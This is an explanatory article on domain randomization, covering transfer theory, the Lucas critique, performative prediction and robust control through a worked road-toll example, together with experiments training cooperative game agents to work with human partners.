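When training draws from an infinite set of simulated worlds, the chance of drawing exactly the real one is zero, so training can help only if what works in nearby worlds also works in the real one. Chen and colleagues therefore require the trained policy's score to change gradually as the world changes, at least close to the real world. Friction often meets this condition, since a slightly more slippery floor usually makes a robot slightly worse at walking. The condition fails for a council vote, where a one-point change in support can reverse the outcome.

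Chen and colleagues prove that without this condition the loss can again grow in proportion to H, even when every action can be undone. Their example for a 100-step episode has 405 worlds and two actions. The safe action always earns half a point. The risky action earns less than a quarter of a point in 404 of the worlds and a full point in the remaining one. Taking the risky action once loses more than a quarter of a point in each of the 404 ordinary worlds, or more than 101 points in total. In the exceptional world, switching to it gains at most 50 points over the episode. The policy with the best average therefore never takes the risky action, so it cannot detect the exceptional world and loses 50 of the 100 points available there.

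The exceptional world has no similar worlds around it that would make the risky action worth trying, so the example is as much about low probability as about abrupt changes. Similarly, a planner who draws from a long list of scenarios may end up with a plan that doesn't account for a rare scenario on the list.

### Enough probability lies near the truth

The bound for infinite sets divides by the probability of drawing a world close to the real one. This probability can be extremely small. Suppose a simulator has ten parameters, and each has a 0.2 chance of landing near its true value. If the draws are independent, the chance that all ten do so at once is

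$$0.2^{10} \approx 0.0000001,$$

or about one draw in ten million. Dividing by this probability makes the bound about ten million times larger. Since the loss over 100 steps cannot exceed 100, such a bound contains no information.

The policy may still work, because the theorem gives only an upper limit on the loss, and the actual loss can be small even when that limit is too high to be informative. The calculation also treats all ten parameters as equally important, but many barely matter, like the mass of an idealized rolling ball. If only three of the ten affect the result, the relevant probability is 0.2³, or one in 125. Finally, the proof allows for all the policy's losses to fall on worlds near the real one, but a policy that handles both higher and lower friction will often handle the values in between, even if training rarely produced them.

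OpenAI's robot hand results support this more optimistic reading. Wider randomization ranges made training less likely to sample a simulation very close to the real world, yet the policies trained on them did better on the real hand.

Widening a range makes it more likely to include the true value but spreads the probability more thinly. If planners double the width of all ten ranges, the chance that a random sample falls near the true value of every parameter drops by a factor of 1,024. The city's planners could ignore the agency's exact delay if it hardly affected the outcome, but they would need to know that in advance.

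### Using real data to set the ranges

Data from the real system can concentrate the probability near the true parameter values. The clearest results concern linear quadratic control, in which the next state is a weighted sum of the current state and the action, plus noise, and the penalty to be minimized depends on the squares of both. *Domain Randomization is Sample Efficient for Linear Quadratic Control* (Fujinami, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of designing a controller from N experiments: treating the best estimate as exact, designing for the worst case within the range that the data allow, and using domain randomization over that range.

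One of their examples shows the danger of trusting the estimate. A system's deviation from its target grows by 5 percent per step without intervention, but the engineers estimate 1 percent. Because the objective penalizes control heavily, the best controller for their estimate removes only 4.24 percentage points of growth per step. That would be more than enough if the estimate were right, but the deviation actually grows by 0.76 percent per step indefinitely. Designing for the worst case over a range of growth rates that includes the true one avoids this outcome.

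Fujinami and colleagues prove that, with enough data, the performance gap between a controller trained with domain randomization and the optimal controller shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the amount of data, and that no method can achieve a better rate. The randomization range must narrow as data accumulate to achieve this rate, because their bound includes a term that grows with the width of the range. The result fits Rizvi and Tomar's pendulum experiment, in which randomizing over a wide range that included the true value did much worse than using a few measurements.

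The theory is less complete when data are scarce. In 500 simulated runs, both domain randomization and worst-case design typically stabilized the system after fewer experiments than treating the estimate as exact did. Fujinami and colleagues could prove this advantage only for worst-case design. They also leave open what happens when the real system does not fit the model at all, although they consider robustness to such errors a key reason for domain randomization's success with robots.

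Theorists have also begun to analyze whether training finds the best policy instead of assuming that it does. *Policy Iteration for Domain Randomized Linear Quadratic Systems* (2026) presents an algorithm for linear systems that keeps the system stable and lowers the average cost over the sampled systems at every round. Proving that it reaches the best controller requires a further condition. The paper leaves nonlinear and time-varying systems for future work, so its results do not yet cover a city's politics, which is nonlinear and changes over time.

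Fickinger and colleagues study a more general case, in which engineers fit the distribution of simulator parameters to existing records before training. Their method chooses the distribution that makes the recorded events most likely. They prove that this distribution narrows to the true values as the records grow, provided that the simulator can represent the real system, the records contain enough information to identify it, and the process that produced the records keeps the same statistical behavior over time.

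If the records lack the necessary information, the fitted distribution narrows only to a set of possibilities that explain the data equally well. No method can separate these possibilities using more records of the same kind. For example, traffic counts from years without a charge fit a city where 60 percent of drivers would pay as well as one where 95 percent would. If the simulator cannot represent the real system, the method converges on the best available fit, which is still wrong however much data there is.

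### Simulation optimization bias

Planners also want to predict how well a trained policy will perform, but its score in simulation is usually too high. When a computer picks the highest-scoring policy from many, it is likely to pick one whose score the simulator's errors have raised. Muratore and colleagues call this overestimate simulation optimization bias, and decision analysts call the general problem the optimizer's curse.

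Suppose 100 plans are each worth 50 points, and a simulator estimates each plan's value with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of 10. The highest estimate will be about 75 on average. Planners who choose the plan with the highest estimate will therefore get about 25 points less than predicted, on average, even though the simulator's estimate of each plan is unbiased.

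For n randomly drawn worlds, the bias follows from the inequality

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\pi}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}J(\pi,\xi_i)\Big] \;\ge\; \max_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{\xi}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big].$$

The left side is the expected score of the winning policy on the sampled worlds used to select it. The right side is the best average score any policy can achieve over the whole range. The inequality holds because the policy with that best average is also a candidate, so the winner scores at least as high as it does on the sampled worlds.

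According to Muratore and colleagues, the bias shrinks on average as the number of worlds increases, and engineers can use an estimate of its upper limit to decide when to stop training. In the example, if the errors are independent from one world to the next, averaging each plan's score over 25 worlds reduces the standard deviation from 10 to 2, and the winning plan scores about 55 instead of 75. The city's planners could select a scheme on one set of simulated cities and estimate its value on a fresh set.

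This remedy works only for errors that differ between the simulated worlds. Muratore and colleagues define the bias for transfer from a sample of worlds to another from the same distribution, so it excludes errors that all the worlds share. If every simulated city lacks a court, the schemes with the weakest legal basis may look good in all of them, and simulating more cities will not correct the ranking.

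## Arguments that social uncertainty does not fit into ranges, and the replies

The theorems on transfer assume that the real world is among the simulated ones. Long before domain randomization existed, economists and philosophers gave reasons to doubt that anyone could meet this condition in social affairs. They argued that nobody can list every possibility in advance, that relationships measured under one public policy change under another, and that people react to plans.

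### Possibilities that nobody can list

Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, distinguished three ways of arriving at a probability. The chance of rolling a six follows from the symmetry of the die. The chance that a building will burn down comes from the records of many similar buildings. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory has neither a symmetry to reason from nor enough similar cases to count, and so must rely on an estimate. Knight called measurable uncertainty "risk" and reserved "uncertainty" for the unmeasurable kind, which economists now call Knightian uncertainty.

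The chance that a court will block a city's new road charge resembles the factory case. Planners can write down a range of 5 to 40 percent, but no record supports those limits or the assumption that all values between them are equally likely. In the factory case, the manufacturer knows that the expansion might fail, so Knight's objection concerns the distribution p(ξ) more than the list of possibilities.

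Knight did not think the boundary was sharp, because nothing is absolutely unique and people can always group loosely similar cases. They can also judge an estimate by the past record of the person who made it. The city could check how often courts have blocked similar charges and how often its lawyers' predictions have come true. Precise probabilities are also unnecessary when one plan does best under every plausible weighting. But they matter when the best plan depends on whether the risk is 5 or 40 percent, because a range that includes both values doesn't show which plan to choose.

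The statistician Leonard Savage had a different worry, that a planner often cannot list the possible states of the world. Savage's theory of rational choice asks the planner to consider every possible state, work out what each action would lead to in each one, and choose the action with the best average result. *The Foundations of Statistics*, first published in 1954, sums this up as "Look before you leap", a proverb quoted by Savage's son in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020). But Savage (1972) conceded that nobody could follow the principle in full, even to plan a picnic or play a game of chess. The theory was meant for "small worlds", simplified problems in which the planner can list the states. According to Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Savage called it "preposterous" to apply the theory anywhere else, though many of its modern users do so.

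A randomized simulator is a small world in Savage's sense, and Karl Popper gave a reason why some social problems can never be reduced to one. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly affects history, and that nobody can know today what people will discover only tomorrow. He concluded that nobody can scientifically predict the course of history. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre developed the point in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, a Stone Age forecaster who predicted the invention of the wheel would have to explain what a wheel is, and would thereby have invented it. A modeller who tries to include a legal argument that no lawyer has yet thought of faces the same difficulty.

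This argument is sound, but it rules out less than it seems to. A modeller can vary the effects of an invention without knowing what it is, as with OpenAI's random networks. Planners who had never imagined ride-hailing apps could still have simulated a sudden 30 percent fall in paying traffic. Popper also accepted that social scientists can predict what will happen under given conditions, which is all a simulator has to do. And most threats to a road charge, such as lawsuits, evasion and elections, are old. If a planner leaves out the court, that is an oversight, which a colleague or a checklist might correct.

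*Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) offers a partial answer to what planners should do when they discover a missing possibility. In this theory, a state of the world specifies the consequence of every available action. Two actions, such as charging drivers or not, and two consequences, such as a balanced budget or a deficit, give 2² = 4 states. If the planners learn of a third consequence, such as having to refund the drivers, there are 3² = 9 states. If they instead learn of a third action, such as selling permits, there are 2³ = 8.

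Karni and Vierø prove that someone whose preferences stay consistent through such a discovery will keep the old relative odds. Suppose the planners thought that charging drivers was twice as likely to balance the budget as to leave a deficit. If they now give refunds a probability of 25 percent, a balanced budget gets 50 percent and a deficit gets 25 percent. The theory does not determine the probability of refunds, but Karni and Vierø reply that standard Bayesian theory does not determine starting probabilities either.

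A discovery may mean the old odds are no longer justified. For example, learning that a court can cancel the charge might show that the council never had the final say, which would undermine every scenario that assumed it did. In later work, Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states that previously seemed possible.

These rules apply only after the discovery. Karni and Vierø (2014) also model people who expect to learn of something they cannot yet imagine, and who attach a probability and a value to it. For a city, this could justify keeping money in reserve or signing shorter contracts. However, the size of the reserve would be a matter of judgement, and no training algorithm can produce a detailed response to an event that nobody has specified.

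### Relationships that change with public policy

By the 1970s, economists were using large statistical models to advise governments. They fitted a model's parameters to past data, changed a tax rate or the growth of the money supply in the model, and compared the simulated results. Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that such comparisons were invalid however well the model had forecast in the past. The parameters summarize decisions that people and firms make based on what they expect the government to do. When the government follows a new rule, those expectations change, and so do the parameters.

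Lucas treated a public policy as a rule that maps the state of the economy to what the government does next, so it is also a policy in the robotics sense. In the notation of domain randomization, the critique replaces p(ξ) with a distribution that depends on the policy:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim p(\xi\mid\pi)}\big[\,J(\pi,\xi)\,\big]$$

One of Lucas's examples shows how much this can matter. An investment tax credit refunds part of the price of new equipment. The economists Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had estimated the effects of such credits by treating every change as permanent. But governments often use them as a temporary stimulus, and firms that expect a credit to end will hurry to buy while it lasts. Lucas compared the increase in the equipment firms want when a temporary credit begins with the increase under a permanent one. The ratio is

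$$\frac{1+r+(q-p)(1-\delta)}{r+\delta}$$

where r is the annual cost of capital, δ is the share of its value that equipment loses each year, p is the chance that a credit continues into the next year, and q is the chance that an absent credit returns. Lucas set r to 0.14 and δ to 0.15. For a credit that lasts one year and then stays away for an average of five, p is 0 and q is 1/5, so the ratio is about 4.5. For one that returns almost every time it lapses, the ratio is about 7. Lucas expected somewhat smaller figures if firms took more than a year to adjust.

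A modeller who varied the permanent-credit estimate by 50 percent in either direction would have missed the answer in both cases.

Letting parameters drift at random is only a partial remedy. Lucas noted that economic forecasters similarly kept adjusting their models to recent errors, and that this worked well for short-term forecasts. But if a parameter takes independent random steps with a standard deviation of 1 each month, its standard deviation reaches 10 after 100 months and keeps growing. People also react to the plan itself, which random drift does not simulate. Random drift might help a city manage an existing charge over the next few months, but it is a poor basis for choosing between charges.

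Lucas's own remedy was to model how behavior depends on the government's rule. This requires finding deeper parameters that stay fixed when the rule changes. In another of the examples, a seller sees the price of a product rise but cannot tell whether demand for that product has risen or all prices are going up. Sellers therefore increase output by only part of what a real rise in demand would justify. The strength of their response is

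$$b\cdot\frac{\tau^{2}}{\sigma^{2}+\tau^{2}}$$

where b measures how readily sellers shift production from one period to another, τ² is the variance of prices between markets, and σ² is the variance of the general price level. Lucas expected b to be reasonably stable, and saw no reason for τ² to vary with the government's management of demand. But σ² increases when public policy makes demand more volatile. If σ² equals τ², the response is b/2, and if σ² then triples, the response falls to b/4. A modeller should therefore randomize b and τ² and calculate the response separately for each public policy, rather than drawing it from a range around b/2.

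For the city, the value commuters place on half an hour of their time is probably closer to a fixed parameter than the share of drivers who pay is. Economists had practical ways to make such adjustments early on. *Rational Expectations and Policy Evaluation in Macroeconometric Models* describes a method for letting expectations respond in existing models, and applies it to two models of the US economy under different rates of money growth. The method assumes people form expectations rationally, so it replaces one structural assumption with another.

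The remedy also requires people to know and understand the new rule. Lucas doubted that anyone could accurately assess the effect of a tax credit introduced in 1962, because it was so new that nobody could say what firms had believed about it. He thought no conceivable model could predict the effects of arbitrary, unannounced decisions. Governments that want to forecast how citizens will respond must therefore tell them the plan.

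A government may change its rule again, even after announcing it, and people can anticipate this and behave accordingly. Grossman, in *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, cites work by Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon showing that this leaves Lucas's approach open to the same critique. Grossman's solution is to also model how governments choose their policies. For the city, that would mean simulating the next council as well as the drivers, who may keep their cars if they expect the opposition to win and abolish the charge.

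### When a plan changes its own data

The philosopher Ian Hacking described a slower kind of reaction, which he called a looping effect. Classifying people can change how they see themselves and behave, and experts then have to revise the classification. His best-known case is multiple personality. As the diagnosis spread in the 1970s and 1980s, patients increasingly behaved in ways that fitted it, and the typical number of personalities per patient grew.

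Looping can make the chosen parameters themselves inadequate. A city may begin with two kinds of driver, those who pay and those who evade. If some evaders come to see themselves as protesters, no range for a single compliance rate captures the change. However, a plan lasting a few months may end before the categories shift.

Many reactions are simpler, but a randomized simulator can still model them wrongly, as a hypothetical road toll shows. A planner can set a toll of up to 9 dollars and wants as much revenue as possible. The simulator draws the number of drivers from 80 to 120 regardless of the toll, so a 9-dollar toll yields the most revenue in every run, 900 dollars on average. In reality, 100 drivers would come if the road were free, and each dollar of toll deters 10 of them. The 9-dollar toll therefore leaves only 10 drivers and raises 90 dollars, whereas a 5-dollar toll would leave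 50 drivers and raise 250 dollars.

The true number of drivers at a toll of zero is exactly in the middle of the planner's range. Widening the range to 10 to 300 would not help. The simulation leaves out the link between the toll and the traffic, so a toll of 9 dollars would still come out best in every run.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, analyze such situations mathematically. They are mainly concerned with predictive models, such as one that a bank uses to set interest rates. If the bank predicts that a customer will default and charges more interest as a result, the higher cost makes default more likely. Their definitions apply equally to a toll. Let θ be the decision, D(θ) the distribution of data z that results from it, and ℓ(z; θ) the loss, which here is minus the revenue. The optimal decision is

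$$\theta_{\text{PO}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big]$$

and a stable decision satisfies

$$\theta_{\text{PS}} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

The optimal decision accounts for how each alternative would change the data. A stable decision is only the best one for the data it produces, so refitting the model to new data will not reveal that another decision would be better. In the example, a toll of 5 dollars is optimal and a toll of 9 dollars is stable. After setting the toll at 9 dollars, the planner observes 10 drivers, replaces the simulator's range of 80 to 120 with 10, and again finds that 9 dollars is best.

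Perdomo and colleagues also prove when repeated refitting converges to a single stable point. The condition is

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Here ε limits how far the data can shift for each unit of change in the decision. The loss must curve upwards by at least γ around its minimum, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change as the decision or the data change. When the condition holds, each round divides the distance to the stable point by at least γ/(εβ).

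Suppose a city publishes a forecast of the number of cars, and some drivers stay at home if the forecast is high. With a squared-error loss, γ/β is 1, so refitting converges if each extra car in the forecast keeps fewer than one car off the road. If actual traffic is 150 minus half the forecast, a first forecast of 150 gives 75 cars. The city then forecasts 75 and gets 112.5, then forecasts 112.5 and gets about 94, and the numbers approach 100, where the forecast matches the traffic. If traffic is instead 200 minus the full forecast, a forecast of 150 gives 50 cars, a forecast of 50 gives 150, and the numbers alternate forever.

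A public forecast can therefore be accurate even when people react to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that this is possible if people's reactions change continuously with the forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later review with the same main title, presents the convergence theorem as a step-by-step counterpart of that result. But the theorem's conditions are demanding, and *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that the theorem does not guarantee convergence if any one of them fails.

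Convergence does not guarantee a good decision either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that stable and optimal decisions are at most 2Lε/γ apart, where L measures how sharply the loss changes with the data. This bound does not limit the gap in the toll example, because revenue rises linearly with the toll when traffic is fixed, so the loss has no curvature and γ is zero.

### Randomizing the response

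The obvious repair is to simulate the drivers' response and randomize it too. Suppose the planner still draws the number of drivers at a zero toll from 80 to 120, and also draws the number of drivers each dollar of toll deters from 5 to 15. The best fixed toll is then 5 dollars, which earns 250 dollars on average in simulation and the same amount in reality.

The new range has to be reasonably well centred. If the planner draws the number deterred from a range of 4 to 10, the range still includes the true value, but its average is 7, so the best toll becomes 7.14 dollars. The simulator predicts average revenue of 357, but the toll actually earns 204, which is much better than 90 but well short of 250.

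A memory-based policy could learn drivers' response by experimenting with the toll. If 60 drivers come at 4 dollars and 40 come at 6, each dollar deters 10 drivers, and the planner can settle on 5. But Lucas's argument applies here too. Drivers who know that a toll is a trial may postpone some trips, and will not move house or change jobs because of it, so their response to a temporary toll may be a poor guide to their response to a permanent one.

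Real responses also involve more than one number. A programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested how well researchers can work out the causes of social behaviour under unusually favourable conditions. *The Ground Truth program* (Naugle, Russell and colleagues, 2022) describes how four teams built artificial societies, including a city of 10,000 simulated people. Other teams, who could not see the code, collected data and ran experiments on these societies, then tried to explain what caused events, predict what would happen next and recommend interventions.

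The organizers first limited the data to what researchers might realistically collect, which ruled out surveying the whole population all the time. This proved too difficult, so in the second round they allowed much more sampling and kept the societies about as simple or made them simpler. In the third, the researchers received all the observable data for the prediction and intervention tests. Naugle and colleagues warn that different causes can produce similar results, so a model can predict well for the wrong reasons. They presume that real societies are more complex than the simulated ones.

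Randomizing the response therefore works best when planners roughly know its form, as with the effect of price on demand. If several causal models fit the same records, training on all of them is safer than choosing one, but it gives no protection if every model the planners thought of is wrong about the effects of tolls nobody has tried.

### Opponents and courts

Perdomo and colleagues assume that the same decision always produces the same distribution of data. Drivers' reactions to a price may come close to fitting this assumption, but the reactions of organized opponents do not, because opponents learn, raise money and form alliances. A toll that passed quietly last year may provoke a campaign this year.

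Suppose the planner models the drivers correctly, but opponents will sue over any toll above 4 dollars and have a 40 percent chance of getting it cancelled, leaving no revenue. A toll of 5 dollars then earns 150 on average instead of 250. A toll of 4 dollars avoids the lawsuit and earns 240.

A planner who knows that a lawsuit is possible, but not what toll would provoke it, can randomize that threshold. If the simulator draws the threshold from between 2 and 6 dollars, the best toll is about 3.60 dollars. That toll earns 230 when the real threshold is 4 dollars, which is close to the best possible result. The table compares the four simulators.

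| What the simulator varies | Best toll in simulation | Average revenue in simulation | Real revenue without opponents | Real revenue if opponents sue above 4 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 to 120 drivers, whatever the toll | 9.00 | 900 | 90 | 54 |
| Drivers, and 4 to 10 deterred per dollar | 7.14 | 357 | 204 | 122 |
| Drivers, and 5 to 15 deterred per dollar | 5.00 | 250 | 250 | 150 |
| As in the row above, plus lawsuits above a threshold of 2 to 6 dollars | 3.60 | 194 | 230 | 230 |

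Adding the lawsuit costs the planner 20 dollars if there are no opponents and gains the planner 80 dollars if there are. But this works only because the planner has thought of lawsuits and knows that a lower toll makes them less likely.

A fixed threshold is still a crude model of an opponent. Game theory instead treats opponents as players with their own goals and options. Perdomo and colleagues show that their framework includes Stackelberg games, in which one side commits to a decision and the other then chooses its best reply. In their example, a bank publishes a rule for assessing borrowers, and each applicant adjusts whatever is worth changing, such as the number of open credit lines. The bank's best strategy is the optimal decision defined earlier, which anticipates those replies. They tested refitting in a simulation with real credit records, but used a formula to generate the applicants'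 reactions.

A modeller could use the same approach to give the toll's opponents a budget and a choice between suing, campaigning and giving up, then randomize the budget and how much they dislike the toll. This improves on a fixed threshold because the simulated opponents can change tactics when the planner changes the toll. Their sudden reactions may still keep the plan from stabilizing. Perdomo and colleagues give a simple case in which the outcome flips when the decision crosses a threshold, so refitting alternates between two extremes and there is no stable point. A city could alternate in the same way if it raised the toll after every quiet year and cut it after every protest.

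Simulated opponents can choose only from the moves that the modeller has given them. MacIntyre observed in *After Virtue* that people in real conflicts often play several games at once, so one player may answer a chess move with a tennis lob. The toll's opponents might ignore the courts and persuade the national government to ban road tolls. And if a court rules that the city has no power to charge, a toll at any price earns nothing. The simulator then needs to include an action other than changing the price, such as asking for new legislation before building the toll gates.

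### Guarding against unspecified errors

Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent, whose book *Robustness* (2008) adapts robust control from engineering to economics, tried to protect decisions from model errors that nobody has specified. Their planner has one main model but suspects that it is wrong. To prepare, the planner imagines an adversary who changes the model's probabilities to make the plan fail, and who pays a penalty for every change. In the notation used here, a simple version of the problem is

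$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{q}\;\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\big[J(\pi,\xi)\big]+\kappa\,D(q\,\|\,p)\Big\}$$

where

$$D(q\,\|\,p)=\mathbb{E}_{\xi\sim q}\Big[\log\frac{q(\xi)}{p(\xi)}\Big].$$

Here p is the planner's own distribution, q is the adversary's, and D is the relative entropy between them, which is zero when they are the same and grows as they differ more. The adversary chooses q to minimize the whole expression, so a large κ penalizes distortions heavily and keeps q close to p. A small κ allows large distortions and produces more cautious plans.

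Suppose a toll earns 250, or nothing if a court cancels it, while a permit scheme is certain to earn 200. The planner's model puts the chance of cancellation at 10 percent, so the toll has the higher average, at 225. If κ is 1,000, the adversary raises the chance of cancellation to 12.5 percent. The toll's value, including the penalty, is then 222, and the planner still chooses it. If κ is 100, the adversary raises the chance to 57.5 percent, the toll's value falls to 175, and the planner chooses the permit scheme.

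The choice of κ therefore determines the result. Hansen and Sargent suggest choosing it so that the adversary's model and the planner's would be hard to tell apart using the available data. This is a sensible guide for inflation or traffic, which have long records. For a court case that happens only once, the data rule out almost no models, so the city must again guess how cautious to be.

The method protects against some causes that nobody has listed. In models with random shocks, the adversary can make the shocks larger, more frequent or dependent on past events. Such changes would cover a lasting fall in traffic like the one the neighbouring town's free car parks caused.

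However, relative entropy becomes infinite if q gives any probability to an outcome that is impossible under p. If the planner's model leaves out the court, no value of κ will allow the adversary to cancel the toll. Somebody must first give cancellation a probability above zero. The penalty can then guard against that probability being too small.

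## Experiments with human partners in cooperative games

The most direct way to extend domain randomization to people is to vary an agent's training partners instead of its physical environment. Researchers have trained agents with many simulated partners in cooperative video games, then paired the agents with human strangers. Unlike the arguments about tolls and courts, these experiments test the idea on real human behavior, though in a very simple setting.

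### Why agents fail with strangers

Agents became superhuman at games such as Go through self-play, practising against copies of themselves, but the same method tends to produce poor partners. Suppose two agents meet in a corridor and each must step to one side. In one training run, the copies learn to step to their own right, and in another, to their own left. Either convention lets them pass. But when an agent from one run meets an agent from the other, they step into each other's path every time, and neither has learned how to respond.

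Self-play causes fewer problems in competitive games because each copy of the agent keeps looking for the other's weaknesses, which creates new situations to learn from. Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025) point out in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* that in cooperative games, neither copy has a reason to try anything else once they have found a convention that works.

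The obvious remedy is to practise with both kinds of walker. The objective is then the same as in domain randomization, with a partner in place of the physical parameters:

$$\pi^{*} = \arg\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{\rho \sim P}\big[\,J(\pi,\rho)\,\big]$$

Here ρ is the partner's policy, P is the pool from which training draws partners, and J is the score the two achieve together. Memory helps, as it did with the robot hand, because an agent that meets the same unfamiliar partner again can adjust to that partner's habits.

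In *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) randomly swapped the labels of equivalent options during training, so that agents could not rely on an arbitrary choice between them. In one example, two players each choose one of ten levers and score only if they choose the same one. Nine of the levers are worth 1 point and the tenth is worth 0.9. Self-play agents settle on one of the nine, so two agents trained separately match about one time in nine and average 0.11 points. Other-Play agents choose the tenth lever, the only one that stands out, and always get 0.9. However, designers must list the equivalent options in advance. The method also gives little help to walkers who meet only once in a corridor, since neither side stands out.

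### Fictitious Co-Play

Most experiments with people use a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen, where they put ingredients in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it on a dish and deliver it. Both receive the same reward for each delivery. Carroll and colleagues introduced this test in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019). They recorded people playing, trained a network to imitate them, and trained an agent to work with the imitator. This agent did better with real people than an agent trained through self-play, which suggested that training good partners requires human data.

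In *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021) tried to train agents to cooperate with people without using human data. They cite domain randomization as evidence that varied training conditions make agents more robust, and their method, Fictitious Co-Play, extends the idea to varied partners.

1. Train 32 agents separately, each with copies of itself. They differ only in the random numbers that start their training, but this can be enough to produce different conventions, such as walking clockwise or anticlockwise around a ring-shaped kitchen.
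2. Save each agent before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end. This gives 96 partners at three skill levels for the cost of training 32.
3. Freeze all of them and train a new agent with partners drawn at random. The partners can no longer learn, so the new agent has to adapt to them.

Strouse and colleagues also trained agents with other pools of partners to find out which kinds of variation mattered. The table shows the average number of soups delivered per game with three sets of simulated partners. A network that imitates recorded human play stands in for a human.

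| Training partners | With the stand-in for a human | With varied self-play agents | With untrained agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three skill levels | 10.6 | 11.2 | 8.6 |
| Three skill levels, varied architecture | 9.9 | 11.1 | 8.4 |
| Fully trained only, varied architecture | 7.0 | 8.6 | 3.2 |
| Fully trained only | 4.7 | 6.9 | 1.0 |

Removing the less skilled partners from the pool cut the score with the stand-in by more than half. Varying the partners' architecture (network size and whether they had memory) helped only when the pool did not already vary in skill.

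The number of partners mattered less than how they differed. A pool of four agents, each saved at three skill levels, led to a score of 8.4, compared with 4.7 for 32 fully trained agents. Increasing the number of agents from 32 to 128 raised the score only from 10.6 to 10.8.

The behavior of human players suggests why skill mattered so much. Strouse and colleagues found that people rarely moved, which is unusual among self-play experts but not among the weaker partners in the pool. An agent trained only with experts therefore has little experience with a partner who stands in its way.

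In the human test, 114 people recruited online each played 20 one-minute rounds in five kitchens, with agents in random order, and earned ten cents per soup. Teams with a Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered the most soups on average, more even than teams whose agent had trained on a model of human play. Participants also preferred it to each of the other agents, although the preference over the agent trained on the human model was barely significant (p = 0.047). One participant noticed that some partners seemed to know they had to move around a person, while others got stuck.

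The Fictitious Co-Play agent never trained on human data, but Strouse and colleagues used a stand-in for human players, built from recorded human games, to choose the size of the pool of training partners and decide which agents to test with people. Similarly, OpenAI trained its robot-hand policies only in simulation but used the real hand to tune the simulator.

*Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) also supports training with weaker partners. It reports that agents trained with varied, suboptimal partners coordinated well with 40 people in 60-second games, though scores with people were generally lower than scores between agents.

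An agent can also do well on average and still fail completely in some cases, as happened with the lunar lander's weaker engines. *PopGen* (2026) reports that a Fictitious Co-Play agent scored zero in Overcooked with the worst of the simulated partners held out of training.

### Generating new partners

A pool of separate agents leaves out playing styles that fall between theirs. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses a generative model to fill in some of these styles. One network compresses a recorded game into a short list of numbers that represents a player's style, and another turns such a list into actions. Sampling new lists produces new partners, including some whose styles fall between those of the recorded players.

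Eighty people played one-minute games with the resulting agents. The harder kitchen offered both onions and tomatoes, so the cooks also had to agree on a recipe, and a wrong ingredient could ruin the soup. In that kitchen, an agent trained with generated partners scored 88, while an agent trained directly with the pool of partners used to train the generator scored 64.

The generator could not make up for a strategy that was missing from its training data. One of the pools contained no partners that used tomatoes, so the generator trained on it never produced such partners, and the resulting agent played poorly with people.

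Human data was also more useful than Strouse and colleagues' results had suggested. In the harder kitchen, training with a model of human play was the best of the existing methods. The best agent overall combined both sources of data, using a small number of human games to steer the generator towards human-like partners.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, had already argued that simulated partners would not be enough for tasks that depend on exactly how people fall short of optimal play. They assumed that people are usually closer to optimal than to random, so they proposed starting with a model of near-optimal behavior and using scarce human data to learn how people differ from it. Their evidence came from simulated users, so it does not show how much human data real tasks need.

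### Searching for difficult partners

Drawing partners at random can waste training time on those the agent already handles well. An alternative is to search for partners it handles badly, but searching only for the lowest team score finds saboteurs, such as partners who stand in a corner or deliberately block the way. They produce a very low score whatever the agent does, so the agent learns little from them.

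Chaudhary, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models*, searched for high regret instead. Their method, GOAT, measures regret as

$$\mathrm{Regret}(\rho,\pi) = J(\rho,\rho) - J(\pi,\rho),$$

the partner's score with a copy of itself minus its score with the agent. The score with the copy serves as an estimate of what a better teammate could have achieved. The following made-up numbers are for a kitchen that needs two cooks.

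| Simulated partner | Score with its copy | Score with the agent | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stands in a corner | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Passes dishes before onions | 200 | 60 | 140 |
| Cooperates only after a secret signal | 200 | 0 | 200 |

Searching for the partner with which the agent scores lowest could select the partner in the corner. Searching for high regret would not select it, because it scores no better with a copy of itself than with the agent. The partner who passes dishes first is useful for training because the agent could learn to work with it.

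However, regret alone would favour the partner with the secret signal, which cooperates with its copy and sabotages everybody else. Chaudhary and colleagues prevent this by training a generative model on cooperative play and then freezing it. The search chooses only among partners the frozen model can produce, so it cannot add new ways to sabotage. When they searched the same model for the lowest score instead of the highest regret, the search mostly chose unproductive partners, including one that stood still in a corner. The resulting agent did worse with a stand-in for a human.

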